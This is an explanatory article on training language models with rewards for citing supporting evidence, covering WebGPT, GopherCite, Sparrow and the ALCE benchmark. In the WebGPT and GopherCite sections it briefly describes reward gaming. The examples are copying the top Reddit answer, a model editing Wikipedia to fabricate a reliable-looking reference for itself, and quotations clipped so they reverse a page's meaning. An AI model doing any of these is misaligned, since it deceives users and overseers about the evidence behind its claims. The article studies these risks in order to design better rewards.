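# Rewarding language models for citing evidence that supports their claims

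## What it means for a source to support a claim

An attribution reward is a training signal for language models that rises when the evidence an answer cites supports the answer's claims. Language models learn to predict the next word from very large amounts of text, and they can write fluently about almost any subject without indicating where a statement came from. Some of their statements are plausible but false, and researchers call these hallucinations. From about 2021, developers began training models to look up documents and quote or cite them alongside their answers. OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite were two early examples. More recent work applies similar rewards to search agents, which are models that run many searches before they answer.

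Citations let readers open the source and check it. WebGPT's developers also wanted references for the people who grade answers during training.

### Why support is easier to grade than truth

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to browse the web and answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The training relied on human graders' comparisons of pairs of answers. One question was why people decided that certain words are "bad". To check whether an answer was true, a grader would have to read up on the history of swearing, and two graders might read different things and reach different verdicts. Nakano and colleagues thought such independent research would be difficult and subjective, so instead of requiring it, they had graders judge whether each claim had enough support.

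They gave three reasons. First, the feedback should be more accurate, because claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and a person can check a claim against a passage much more easily than against the world. Second, the feedback should be less noisy, because the comparison can follow an unambiguous written procedure. Graders who follow the same procedure agree more often, so training needs fewer judgements. The third reason was transparency, because users can check the sources themselves.

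This is persuasive as common sense, and the authors add that their graders had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. Two graders agreed on which of two answers was better about 73% of the time (counting a neutral verdict against a definite one as half an agreement), and each comparison took around ten minutes. But these graders had references throughout and were judging usefulness and coherence as well as support, so the 73% doesn't show how much the references contributed.

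If a model cites a long web page with only a link, the grader has to find the relevant sentence. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) therefore had GopherCite attach an exact quotation to each answer, which lets a person check it faster and more specifically.

Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that if graders look only at the references a model has picked, training favours references that graders will find convincing, even where those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

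### The "according to" test

Graders need a definition of support that they can apply to one claim and one passage. The most influential is "Attributable to Identified Sources", a framework that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Later papers usually date it 2023, when the journal version appeared.

A claim *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the statement "According to *P*, *s*". The running example uses a short passage about George Harrison, which gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The claim is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The passage doesn't give his age, but anyone can work it out from the two dates, so it is reasonable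 to conclude that "according to this passage, he was 25".

So support allows some inference, and the definition's "chosen level of confidence" leaves room for a looser or stricter standard. In a harder example from Rashkin and colleagues, a passage gives the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. Some readers will fill in these steps without noticing, while others will refuse to.

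Whether a source supports a sentence also depends on context. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until the reader knows who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. The framework therefore replaces each sentence with what linguists call its *explicature*, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and stands on its own, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released." The date of the statement matters too, since "Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and true in 2021. A sentence passes if the system supplies a source with it, the sentence is intelligible in its context, its paraphrase is a statement that can stand alone (a question can't pass), and "according to" holds for that paraphrase.

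Human judges first read the model's output with the source hidden and decided whether they could understand it. Rashkin and colleagues had found that judges who could see the source were too forgiving, presumably because it filled the gaps left by unclear wording. The judges then saw the source and decided whether it supported *all* of the information in the output. An output failed if it had a single unsupported detail, misleading wording, or a missing piece of context. Five people judged each example, and their agreement was moderate to high depending on the task, which suggests that the test is usable but that some disagreement remains even with careful instructions.

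Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the source's quality to separate measures. They take the source as a given reference and do not judge whether claims are factually true. Under their framework, a claim is supported if the cited passage, assumed to be correct, is enough to establish it.

Training projects have not always used this definition. In WebGPT, a claim counted as supported if a *reliable* reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. GopherCite's raters had to find the evidence sufficient to convince them that the whole answer was true, and their instructions told them to reject an answer they knew was false. Suppose a model writes that the solar system has nine planets and quotes an encyclopedia from 1990. The claim passes the "according to" test. A GopherCite rater who knows that Pluto is no longer classed as a planet would fail it, and a WebGPT grader's verdict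 would depend on whether a 1990 encyclopedia counts as reliable. Both projects let some of the graders' own knowledge affect a judgement that was supposed to exclude it. That probably improves the training data a little, at least on topics the graders know, but it makes "supported" rates hard to compare between papers.

### Supported or not, true or false

Since support takes the passage for granted, it can come apart from truth in both directions. Four invented claims of the sort that someone might ask a chatbot about:

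| Claim | What the cited source contains | The facts | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library closes at six on Saturdays. | The library's current opening hours, with six o'clock for Saturday | It closes at six. | Supported and true |
| The number 12 bus stops at the hospital. | Last year's timetable, with a hospital stop on route 12 | The route changed in spring, and the bus now goes past the station. | Supported and false |
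| The town pool is 25 metres long. | The pool's ticket prices | It is 25 metres long. | Unsupported and true |
| The bakery on Mill Street opens on Sundays. | A review that praises its rye bread | It shuts on Sundays. | Unsupported and false |

A reward that depends only on support gives true and false claims the same score when the cited sources support them. It also treats all unsupported claims alike, even though the true ones could have served the user well. When the sources are usually right, few supported claims are false, so rewarding support is a practical substitute for rewarding truth.

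A model can fix the unsupported claim about the pool's length by citing a page that gives the length or by leaving the length out. A reward that only penalises unsupported claims scores both fixes the same.

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, make a related distinction between two faults that a single support score doesn't separate. In their example, a model receives several documents and must find the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model answers "1960", no combination of the documents could support the answer, so the response is at fault. If it answers "28 March 2004" but cites only the second document, the answer is correct but the citation is incomplete, because that document alone doesn't show that Kinshasa is the capital.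 They tested 18 models, and even strong ones sometimes cited incompletely. For correct answers that required combining two to four passages, GPT-5.2 cited an average of 87% of the necessary passages. When one passage was enough, it cited the right one almost every time.

### Support, origin and truth

When a model cites a source for a claim, one can ask whether the source supports the claim, whether the source led the model to make the claim, and whether the claim is true. People tend to assume that if the answer to one of these questions is yes, the others are too. This is often roughly right for careful human scholars, because they mostly read the source before they write the sentence.

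Language models can answer many questions without a document, though, using what they learned in training. A model asked for the capital of Australia with a citation may answer "Canberra" from memory and then cite a page that contains the word. The claim is true and the page supports it, but the page had no part in producing it. Buchmann and Gurevych call finding evidence that passes the "according to" test *corroborative* attribution, and estimating how much a passage affected the output *contributive* attribution. Researchers often measure the contributive kind by deleting a passage from the model's input and checking how much the probability of the answer changes. Comparing the claim with the passage cannot reveal this effect.

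A source can also lead a model to a claim without supporting it. For example, a model might read a recipe that gives an oven temperature of 350 degrees Fahrenheit and write "350 degrees Celsius".

GopherCite's design shows how far apart support and origin can be in a real system. The model writes its answer first and the quotation second, so that formally the probability of a response splits into two factors:

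$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{documents}) \times P(\text{quotation} \mid \text{answer}, \text{question}, \text{documents})$$

The model has access to the documents both when it writes its answer and when it selects a quotation, so they may well shape the answer. But it writes the answer first, then selects a quotation to fit it. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their training encourages answers that agree with the evidence but doesn't guarantee that the evidence is the reason for the claim. Similarly, a person can inspect WebGPT's browsing log to see which pages the model opened and what it quoted, but still not know whether the answer would have differed without them.

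### How training uses a reward

The methods that turn judgements of support into changes in a model share a small vocabulary.

*Retrieval* is the step that finds documents relevant to a question and puts their text into the model's input. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google Search. WebGPT wrote its own Bing queries, followed links and marked passages to quote. Other systems use a trained retriever, which converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers best match the question's.

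In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces an answer, some procedure gives it a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more probable. The reward may come from a person, a simple program or another model. The algorithm uses only the reward, so it reinforces whatever raises the reward, including behavior nobody meant to encourage.

Training takes far more answers than people can grade, so developers collect a limited set of human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer. In WebGPT, the reward model scores each answer, and a one-point lead corresponds to a predicted chance of about 73% that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

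A reward model only approximates people's preferences, so a model trained with it can drift towards answers that score well but that people dislike. The usual way to limit this is a *KL penalty*, which subtracts from the reward in proportion to how far the model's probabilities for each next word have moved from those of the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Menick and colleagues also used the penalty to stop the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

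*Best-of-n* uses the same reward model without training the language model further. The system samples *n* answers to a question, 64 in WebGPT's largest configuration, and returns the one with the highest score. Generating and scoring the extra answers adds computation to every question.

*GRPO*, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) recounts. An older method, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO draws a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another, and *DeepDiver* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning with web search, gives the score of answer *i* in a group of *G* as

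$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *r* is the reward and std the standard deviation. Answers above the group's average become more probable and answers below it less so, and a KL penalty usually applies here as well. Suppose that four answers earn attribution rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 on a scale up to 1. The first gets a positive score and the training reinforces it, although its citations support very little of what it claims. If all four earn the same reward, high or low, every score is zero and the model learns nothing about citation from that question.

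## Rewards learned from human judgements of quoted evidence

WebGPT and GopherCite both learned their rewards from people who compared pairs of answers alongside the quoted evidence. OpenAI and DeepMind have since replaced the underlying language models, so the percentages below don't show how current chatbots perform. The designs are still worth studying because they are simple enough to trace how a rater's judgement of a quotation affects the reward that training increases. Much of the information in that judgement is lost before it reaches the reward, more of it in WebGPT than in GopherCite.

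### WebGPT's browser

GPT-3 could only read and write text, so Nakano and colleagues built it a text-based web browser. At each step the model receives a written summary that includes the question, the part of the current page around a cursor, and a record of its past actions. It replies with one command, the browser carries it out, and the model receives a new summary, which is its only memory of earlier steps.

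The model can search with Bing, follow links, look for a phrase on the page, scroll, or go back. Text that isn't a valid command has no effect but still counts towards a limit, which was 100 actions in the main tests.

To keep a passage, WebGPT issues a quote command and writes the passage out. The browser looks for that text on the current page, ignoring capital letters and spacing, and if it finds a match, it saves the passage as a reference with the page's title and domain name. WebGPT therefore can't invent a quotation, although it can choose an irrelevant one.

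Browsing stops when the model ends it or runs out of actions or room for references. If the model has saved at least one passage, it then receives the question and the saved passages and writes its answer from them. For the question about why certain words are "bad", WebGPT saved five passages from three websites, including three passages from a single Vermont Public Radio page, and cited two of the five in its answer.

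A model trained only on ordinary text doesn't know these commands, so people had to demonstrate them. Contractors answered about 6,200 questions in a graphical version of the same browser, taking around 15 minutes on each, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step is usually called *behaviour cloning*.

Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum for simple explanations, whose answers are on the web. A model could cheat by finding the right thread and quoting its top answer, which would give every claim perfect support. To prevent this, the browser dropped all search results and links that led to Reddit or to Quora, another question-and-answer site. It also showed an error message in place of any page that shared a run of ten words with the question, or with the dataset's reference answer where there was one. These filters make it hard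 to find somebody else's answer to the same question, but they don't stop a model from copying sentences from other pages, and a rater who checks for support has no reason to object to that.

WebGPT could act on the outside world only by sending searches and following links. Nakano and colleagues restricted it because a model that could fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for itself. No human demonstrator had done this, but reinforcement learning would probably reinforce it if the model happened to try it. The researchers judged WebGPT far too weak to get around the restriction.

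### From a rater's notes to one verdict

Raters in WebGPT compare two answers to the same question. A rater first reads the question, and can discard it if it makes no sense. The rater then reads one answer with its references, rates the trustworthiness of the references that the answer relies on, and marks how well each claim is supported and whether it is relevant to the question. After doing the same for the other answer, the rater compares the two on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence, and gives an overall verdict on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Raters do not have to do their own research.

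The instructions gave raters a rough order of priorities for the verdict, starting with unsupported information, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then extra helpful information, then coherence and citation errors, and usually ending with irrelevant material. But raters were free to use their judgement, and for most of the project the interface required only the verdict in nine comparisons out of ten.

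Only the verdict trained the reward model. Nakano and colleagues even merged "much better" with "better", so that each comparison came down to a win, a loss or a tie. If the reward model gives answers *A* and *B* the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, its predicted chance that a rater prefers *A* is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

and training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, with a tie counting as half a win for each side.

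Suppose answer *A* explains everything the user asked but contains one unsupported claim, while answer *B* has a reference for every claim but misses the point of the question. A rater may well choose *A*. The rater's notes record the unsupported claim, but WebGPT's reward model is trained only on which answer won, so it has to learn from thousands of comparisons that unsupported claims tend to count against an answer. WebGPT therefore rewards attribution only indirectly, to the extent that support influenced the raters' choices.

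The researchers tried to recover some of the lost detail by training the reward model to also predict the other annotations, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy on held-out comparisons. The trust ratings may not have had much effect either. The researchers made difficult decisions about which sources deserve trust, but they report that WebGPT did not seem to learn much of this nuance.

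The project collected 21,548 comparisons, using about 16,000 to train the final reward models and the rest only for evaluation. At ten minutes each, the comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours to rate. The raters were 56 contractors, and five of them supplied about half of the project's data, including demonstrations, so those five had a large influence on which answers the reward model learned to prefer.

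### WebGPT's results

The main system applied best-of-64 to the 175-billion-parameter imitation model. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. Nakano and colleagues see this as a sign that the human feedback was essential, because a model that only imitates its demonstrators shouldn't be expected to beat them more than half the time. They acknowledge that it still could if it were less erratic than the demonstrators.

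The raters in this test followed the same procedure as the raters who supplied the training data. The 56% therefore measures how well the system pleased people applying the criteria it had learned from, not the share of claims that had support.

A second test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers. The researchers removed all citations and hired new contractors, who got much shorter instructions and were asked to check doubtful claims with a search engine. The contractors preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues think the test against demonstrators is more meaningful, partly because many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers and accuracy is hard to judge without references.

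They also compared ways of using the reward model. Against the plain imitation model, raters preferred the model trained by reinforcement learning 58% of the time, and best-of-64 68% of the time. Both methods optimise the same reward, so the gap needs explaining. The authors offer several possible reasons:

- Best-of-64 spends far more computation on each question, and many attempts may simply help.
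- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts the system can visit many more sites and judge what it found with hindsight.
- The reward model had mostly seen answers from the imitation model and from best-of-n. It may therefore have been harder to exploit by best-of-n than by reinforcement learning, which moves the model towards unfamiliar answers.
- Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, and best-of-n doesn't.

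Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n brought little benefit over best-of-n alone. The paper speculates that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-n with less to choose from. It also reports that careful tuning of the imitation model had already closed much of the gap first seen between that model and reinforcement learning.

### GopherCite's exact quotations

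GopherCite receives long stretches of the pages that Google Search returns for the question, and does no browsing itself. Menick and colleagues had the model reply in a fixed format, with the answer in angle brackets, the document's title in round brackets, the quotation in square brackets, and percent signs at the boundaries of these parts. For a question about Scooby-Doo, the answer is "A Great Dane dog", the title is that of the page on Scooby-Doo, and the quotation is a sentence about the cartoon that mentions the "talking Great Dane".

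A program can enforce much of this format while the model is writing. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step they assign a probability to every token in their vocabulary. In *constrained sampling*, a program rules out some of the tokens before the model chooses one. The program allows any token in the answer, but the title must match that of a supplied document. In the quotation, it allows only tokens that continue an unbroken passage from those documents, so the model has to quote word for word.

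Without constrained sampling, the largest model copied its quotations exactly about 75% of the time after a short round of supervised training on about 5,000 examples. That is good for so few examples, but altering one quotation in four would have made the format untrustworthy. The constrained sampling was a prototype that didn't cover every case, so during reinforcement learning a second program checked for malformed quotations, wrong titles, missing parts, very short quotations and text that didn't match the source, and applied a fixed penalty if it found any.

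These checks are easy to run, and clever wording can't defeat them. They guarantee that the quoted words occur in a document the search returned and that the title belongs to one of the supplied documents. They don't establish that the passage is relevant to the question, that the claim follows from it, or that the page is any good. One of GopherCite's failures involved a poem called "9-3", about a rugby match after which the pubs ran dry. Asked what day this happened, the system replied "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lines from the poem. The lines mention the shops being closed like Sunday and New Zealand's defeat, but contain no date. The quotation was genuine, but raters rightly marked the answer as unsupported.

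A quotation can also leave out important context. If a page reads "It is a myth that goldfish have a three-second memory", the model could quote only "goldfish have a three-second memory". The quotation would match the text on the page but reverse its meaning, and a reader who sees only the title and the quotation might not notice.

### The "plausible" and "supported" ratings

Menick and colleagues relied on human raters to judge whether genuine quotations supported the answers that cited them. The raters answered two yes-or-no questions about each answer. *Plausible* meant that it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. *Supported* meant that the evidence was enough to convince the rater of the whole answer. An answer can be supported but not plausible. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that it was because they are the only fruit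 with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing exactly that statement. Raters marked this answer as supported but implausible, since it does not explain why the seeds are there.

Raters then chose the better of two answers, following much firmer instructions than WebGPT's. If only one answer passed both questions, they should prefer that one. Otherwise, they could choose based on helpfulness, brevity or natural English. The instructions also warned that the answers came from an untrustworthy model and barred outside tools such as Google. The version for Wikipedia sources told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

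To choose raters, the researchers first rated a set of comparisons themselves, then kept only candidates who agreed with them at least 85% of the time. In the first round 24 of 100 candidates passed, and the pool eventually reached 113. This screening presumably made the data more consistent, but also tied it to the researchers' own understanding of "supported".

GopherCite began with only a handful of human-written examples in the required format, whereas WebGPT had thousands of demonstrations. Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters, generated tens of thousands of candidate answers from a few examples in its prompt, and people selected the good ones. The researchers then trained Gopher on answers that raters had marked as both plausible and supported, and used the improved model to generate more answers for rating. They repeated this cycle four times for short factual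 questions and twice more for longer explanations.

The researchers trained the reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers. They built 5,817 of these automatically, without raters, from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which people had marked claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia. In some of the constructed pairs, the two answers are identical, but one has the proper quotation and the other has random sentences, so the reward model can only get the pair right by using the evidence. When the researchers checked 50 of the constructed pairs by hand, they agreed with the automatic label on 87%.

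Support also had a direct route into the reward model. Besides predicting which answer people preferred, the model had to predict whether raters had marked an answer as both supported and plausible, and training minimised the average of the two errors:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{supported and plausible}}\right)$$

WebGPT's researchers had tried something similar without success. GopherCite may have succeeded because its extra label was a single yes or no that nearly determined the preference, whereas WebGPT's raters could usually skip the detailed annotations, though neither team tested this explanation.

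The reward model's input includes the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the document. Menick and colleagues wanted the reward model to have the same information as a human user, which makes sense if the purpose is to predict what that user will find convincing. But without the document, the reward model can't detect a quotation like the one about goldfish. It also can't detect whether the page as a whole agrees with the quotation, which is one way to end up with the cherry-picked evidence that worried the teams behind both systems.

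### GopherCite's results

The main test used two small sets of questions that, after filtering, had ratings for every system. One had 115 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of factual questions with answers from Wikipedia, and the other had 121 from ELI5. The researchers kept only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link and was neither very long nor very short. They acknowledge that this favours questions whose answers are easier to support, although it also made the human answers better than usual.

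To test how much evidence affects ratings, the researchers paired the correct answers from the Natural Questions dataset with different quotations. Raters judged 3.5% of responses both plausible and supported when the quotation was a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, 19% when it was the article's first sentence, 51% when it was the sentence whose words best matched the question and answer, and 83.5% when it was the paragraph a human annotator had chosen. The answers were the same every time, so the ratings depended on the quotation. Raters still rejected about one in six responses with human-chosen evidence, which puts a rough ceiling on what to expect from a model.

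The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. "Supervised" is the model trained on highly rated answers, before any reinforcement learning.

| System | Natural Questions subset | ELI5 subset |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-of-n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |
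| Correct answer with human-chosen evidence | 83.5% | none available |

Reinforcement learning raised the score for a single answer by about ten points on both Natural Questions and ELI5. Using the reward model to choose the best of 64 answers from the supervised model raised its score by about thirty points on Natural Questions and more than twenty on ELI5, so the reward model was clearly good at identifying answers that raters would accept.

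Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n selection gave mixed results. On Natural Questions, best-of-64 worked better without reinforcement learning, but on ELI5 the reinforcement-learned model stayed ahead at every number of candidates tested. The researchers suggest that the combination fell short on Natural Questions because reinforcement learning had made the sampled answers less diverse and had used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions. The sets are small, and the 90% confidence intervals extend about six to seven points either side of each best-of-n figure, so the five-point gap on Natural Questions could easily be due to chance.

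WebGPT, also trained mostly on ELI5, gained little from adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n. It isn't clear why GopherCite gained more, but one reason may be that its lightly trained supervised model left more for reinforcement learning to improve. Menick and colleagues limited supervised training to 60 steps to preserve the original model's variety, whereas WebGPT's imitation model had been carefully tuned.

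Raters also compared GopherCite's answers with human ones. On Natural Questions, they preferred the best system to the correct answer with human-chosen evidence 49.5% of the time. Against Reddit answers that contained links, the figure was 42.9%. Menick and colleagues say this can't be compared with WebGPT's 69%. GopherCite was compared with a better selection of human answers, and the raters and instructions differed.

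None of these tests measured whether the answers were true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, WebGPT answered truthfully more often than GPT-3, while GopherCite showed no improvement over Gopher. Neither project reports training an otherwise identical system whose raters saw no evidence, so the experiments don't isolate how much the quotations themselves improved the reward.

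### When GopherCite answers "I don't know"

Menick and colleagues also used the reward model's score to decide when the system should abstain. If even the best candidate answer scores below a fixed threshold, the system replies "I don't know". The operator can raise or lower the threshold, depending on how often users will accept not getting an answer. The language model itself always tries to answer, whereas WebGPT's model could learn to decline questions from demonstrations in which people had done so.

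When the threshold was set so that GopherCite attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its attempted answers were plausible and supported on the Natural Questions subset, and more than 80% were on ELI5. The reward model was a better measure of confidence than the language model's own probability for its answer.

On 100 questions from Natural Questions, a system that answers everything gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. With the threshold, it gives about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, and declines 30 questions, roughly 17 of which it would have answered well. The threshold is more useful on ELI5, where about 19 of the 30 declined questions would have had bad answers. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm a bad answer does.

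The 90% is also higher than the 83.5% for human-chosen evidence, but that baseline covered every question, including the hard ones that GopherCite could skip. The study did not include a human baseline with the same option to skip questions.

### LaMDA and Sparrow

Google's LaMDA, a family of chat models from the same period, used human judgements of evidence without any reinforcement learning. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had crowdworkers look up the claims in a chatbot's replies with a search tool and rewrite the replies to fit what they found, adding web addresses. The model then learned to imitate the searching and rewriting. In one example, its first draft suggested that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. The model searched, found no support for this, and replaced it with a sourced remark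 about her background in Japanese flower arrangement. In tests, 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world could be attributed to known sources. "Citation accuracy", which the researchers define as how often a reply gives its sources' addresses when it should, was 65%, and users had to check the cited pages themselves.

DeepMind's Sparrow is closer to GopherCite. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a chatbot that can decide whether to search before it replies. When it searches, the system cuts a fragment of up to 500 characters from a search result, gives it to the model, and shows the same fragment to the rater as evidence. The model doesn't select the quotation, and it reads the evidence before writing its reply, whereas GopherCite writes its answer first and then the supporting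 quotation.

Raters chose among four replies, two with evidence and two without, so the reward model also learned when evidence is unnecessary, as in small talk. As in GopherCite, the reward model was also trained to predict whether replies with evidence were supported and plausible, and Glaese and colleagues report that this extra task improved its predictions of raters' preferences. Another reward model estimated whether a reply broke any rule on a list, such as a ban on stereotypes.

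For factual questions where Sparrow gave evidence, raters found 78% of its replies both plausible and supported. The underlying model, guided only by a prompt, reached 61% when it always searched and 70% when it chose when to search. Training did little to stop people from coaxing Sparrow into stereotypes or medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect this was partly because they hadn't blocked forums, and Sparrow often found convincing search results that supported the replies its rules were meant to prevent.

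## Rewards computed by an entailment model

The reward models in WebGPT and GopherCite learned from human comparisons to give each answer a single score. A reward can also come from an entailment model, which takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the first implies the second. When the premise is the cited passages and the hypothesis is a sentence from the answer, the model applies an automatic version of the "according to" test. It can do this for every sentence and citation in every answer.

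### How ALCE scores citations

The entailment check that later training methods use as a reward was first used to evaluate models. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier work relied on commercial search engines, closed models, and human raters, who are expensive and whose verdicts are hard to reproduce. Their benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), uses fixed questions and document collections. It replaces human raters with TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter entailment model that outputs 1 if the premise implies the hypothesis and 0 otherwise.

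ALCE draws its questions from three datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions with several correct answers, depending on how one reads them. QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists, such as the films with Gong Li in the cast. ELI5 is the Reddit dataset that WebGPT and GopherCite also used. A retriever supplies 100-word passages, and a model writes an answer with up to three citations per sentence.

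Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations support. For a sentence $s$ with a set of cited passages $C$, ALCE joins the passages into one text and asks TRUE whether that text implies the sentence. If $\phi$ stands for TRUE's verdict, the sentence scores 1 when it has at least one citation and

$$\phi(\text{concat}(C), s) = 1$$

and 0 otherwise. Joining the passages lets two sources support a sentence together. "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out" can pass with one passage that gives his date of birth and another that gives the album's release date.

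Citation precision is a score for each citation, averaged over the answer. All citations on an unsupported sentence score 0. On a supported sentence, a citation $c$ scores 1 unless it is irrelevant, which ALCE defines by two conditions that must both hold:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(\text{concat}(C \setminus \{c\}), s) = 1$$

A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the claim by itself and the other cited passages support the claim without it. In the Harrison example, neither passage supports the claim alone, but the two together do, so both citations count. A third citation, to a passage about his death, would be irrelevant and would lower precision to two thirds.

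The test allows redundant citations. A passage that supports the sentence by itself always counts, even if other cited passages do too, because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim and readers may want them to, for instance in medical advice.

However, the test wrongly penalises some citations that support part of a sentence, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that the third passage repeats Harrison's date of birth. Each birth-date passage then counts as irrelevant, because the other two passages suffice without it. Only the release-date passage scores, so precision drops to one third, although a reader would probably accept all three citations. Gao and colleagues tried using ChatGPT to detect partial support, with poor results.

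### Agreement with human raters

Gao and colleagues paid workers to judge citations from three systems on a sample of 100 examples from ASQA and ELI5. TRUE's labels matched the workers' judgments 85.1% of the time on whether a sentence had enough support, and 77.6% of the time on individual citations. When TRUE marked a citation as irrelevant, the workers agreed only about two-thirds of the time, mostly because TRUE has trouble with partial support. A reward based on these labels would therefore penalize a fair number of citations that people consider useful.

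The benchmark also includes an experiment that optimises the check itself. ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and a program kept the one with the highest citation recall according to TRUE, which is best-of-n with an entailment model in place of a reward model. On the sample from ASQA, citation recall rose from 75.3% to 83.9% as measured by TRUE, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% as judged by the workers, roughly half as much. On ELI5 it rose 10.2 points according to TRUE and 8.9 points according to the workers. So selection improved the citations but also favoured some answers that TRUE wrongly accepted. The sample is too small to estimate this effect precisely, but choosing among four candidates is very mild optimisation compared with training.

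An answer can also have excellent citations but be of little use. Gao and colleagues returned the first two sentences of the top retrieved passage as the answer, with a citation to that passage. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but the answers contained only 18.9% of the facts in ASQA's reference answers, against 40.4% for ChatGPT. Returning the whole passage gave 99.4% on both citation scores and 35.1% of the facts, and the problem was clear only from ALCE's separate measure of fluency. A reward based on the citation scores therefore also has to include something that makes the model answer the question.

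### Three rewards for one answer

ALCE only tests models. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, used its scores to train LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters. When prompted with examples, this model supported only 14% of its sentences on ASQA with citations, which leaves reinforcement learning little good behaviour to reinforce. The researchers therefore began with *distillation*, teaching LLaMA-2 to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers to about 3,000 training questions, spread evenly over ALCE's three datasets.

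After distillation they applied three rewards:

- *Key facts found.* Each question has a list of key facts from its reference answer. The answer earns $+w_1$ for each fact it contains and $-w_1$ for each one it lacks. If it contains $h$ facts out of $n$, the reward is $w_1h - w_1(n-h)$.
- *Sentence supported.* Each sentence earns $+w_2$ if TRUE finds that its cited passages imply it, and $-w_2$ if not.
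- *Citation relevant.* Each citation earns $+w_3$ if it passes ALCE's precision test, and $-w_3$ if not.

For ASQA and QAMPARI, a program checks whether an answer contains the reference facts by searching for their exact wording. QAMPARI's lists can be long, so an answer that names five correct items isn't penalized for omitting the rest. ELI5 has only free-form reference answers, so a language model extracted three short claims from each one in advance, and the entailment model checks whether the new answer implies them.

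Huang and colleagues attached each reward to the token where the model finished the thing in question. The reward for a citation falls on its closing bracket, the reward for a sentence on the sentence's last token, and the reward for key facts on the special token that ends the answer. They adapted this arrangement from earlier work on detailed human feedback. The reward for the token at position $t$ is

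$$r_t = r_t^{\text{facts}} + r_t^{\text{sentence}} + r_t^{\text{citation}} - \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{now}}(a_t)}{P_{\text{start}}(a_t)}$$

The first three terms are zero unless the token ends the answer, a sentence or a citation, respectively. A token that ends two of these receives both rewards. The last term is the KL penalty, where $P_{\text{now}}$ and $P_{\text{start}}$ are the probabilities that the current and initial models assign to the token $a_t$ given the preceding text.

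Most tokens don't end a sentence, so they receive only the penalty. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.3, which makes the penalty for doubling a token's probability about 0.21, slightly more than the 0.2 reward for a supported sentence.

### An example with every weight at 0.2

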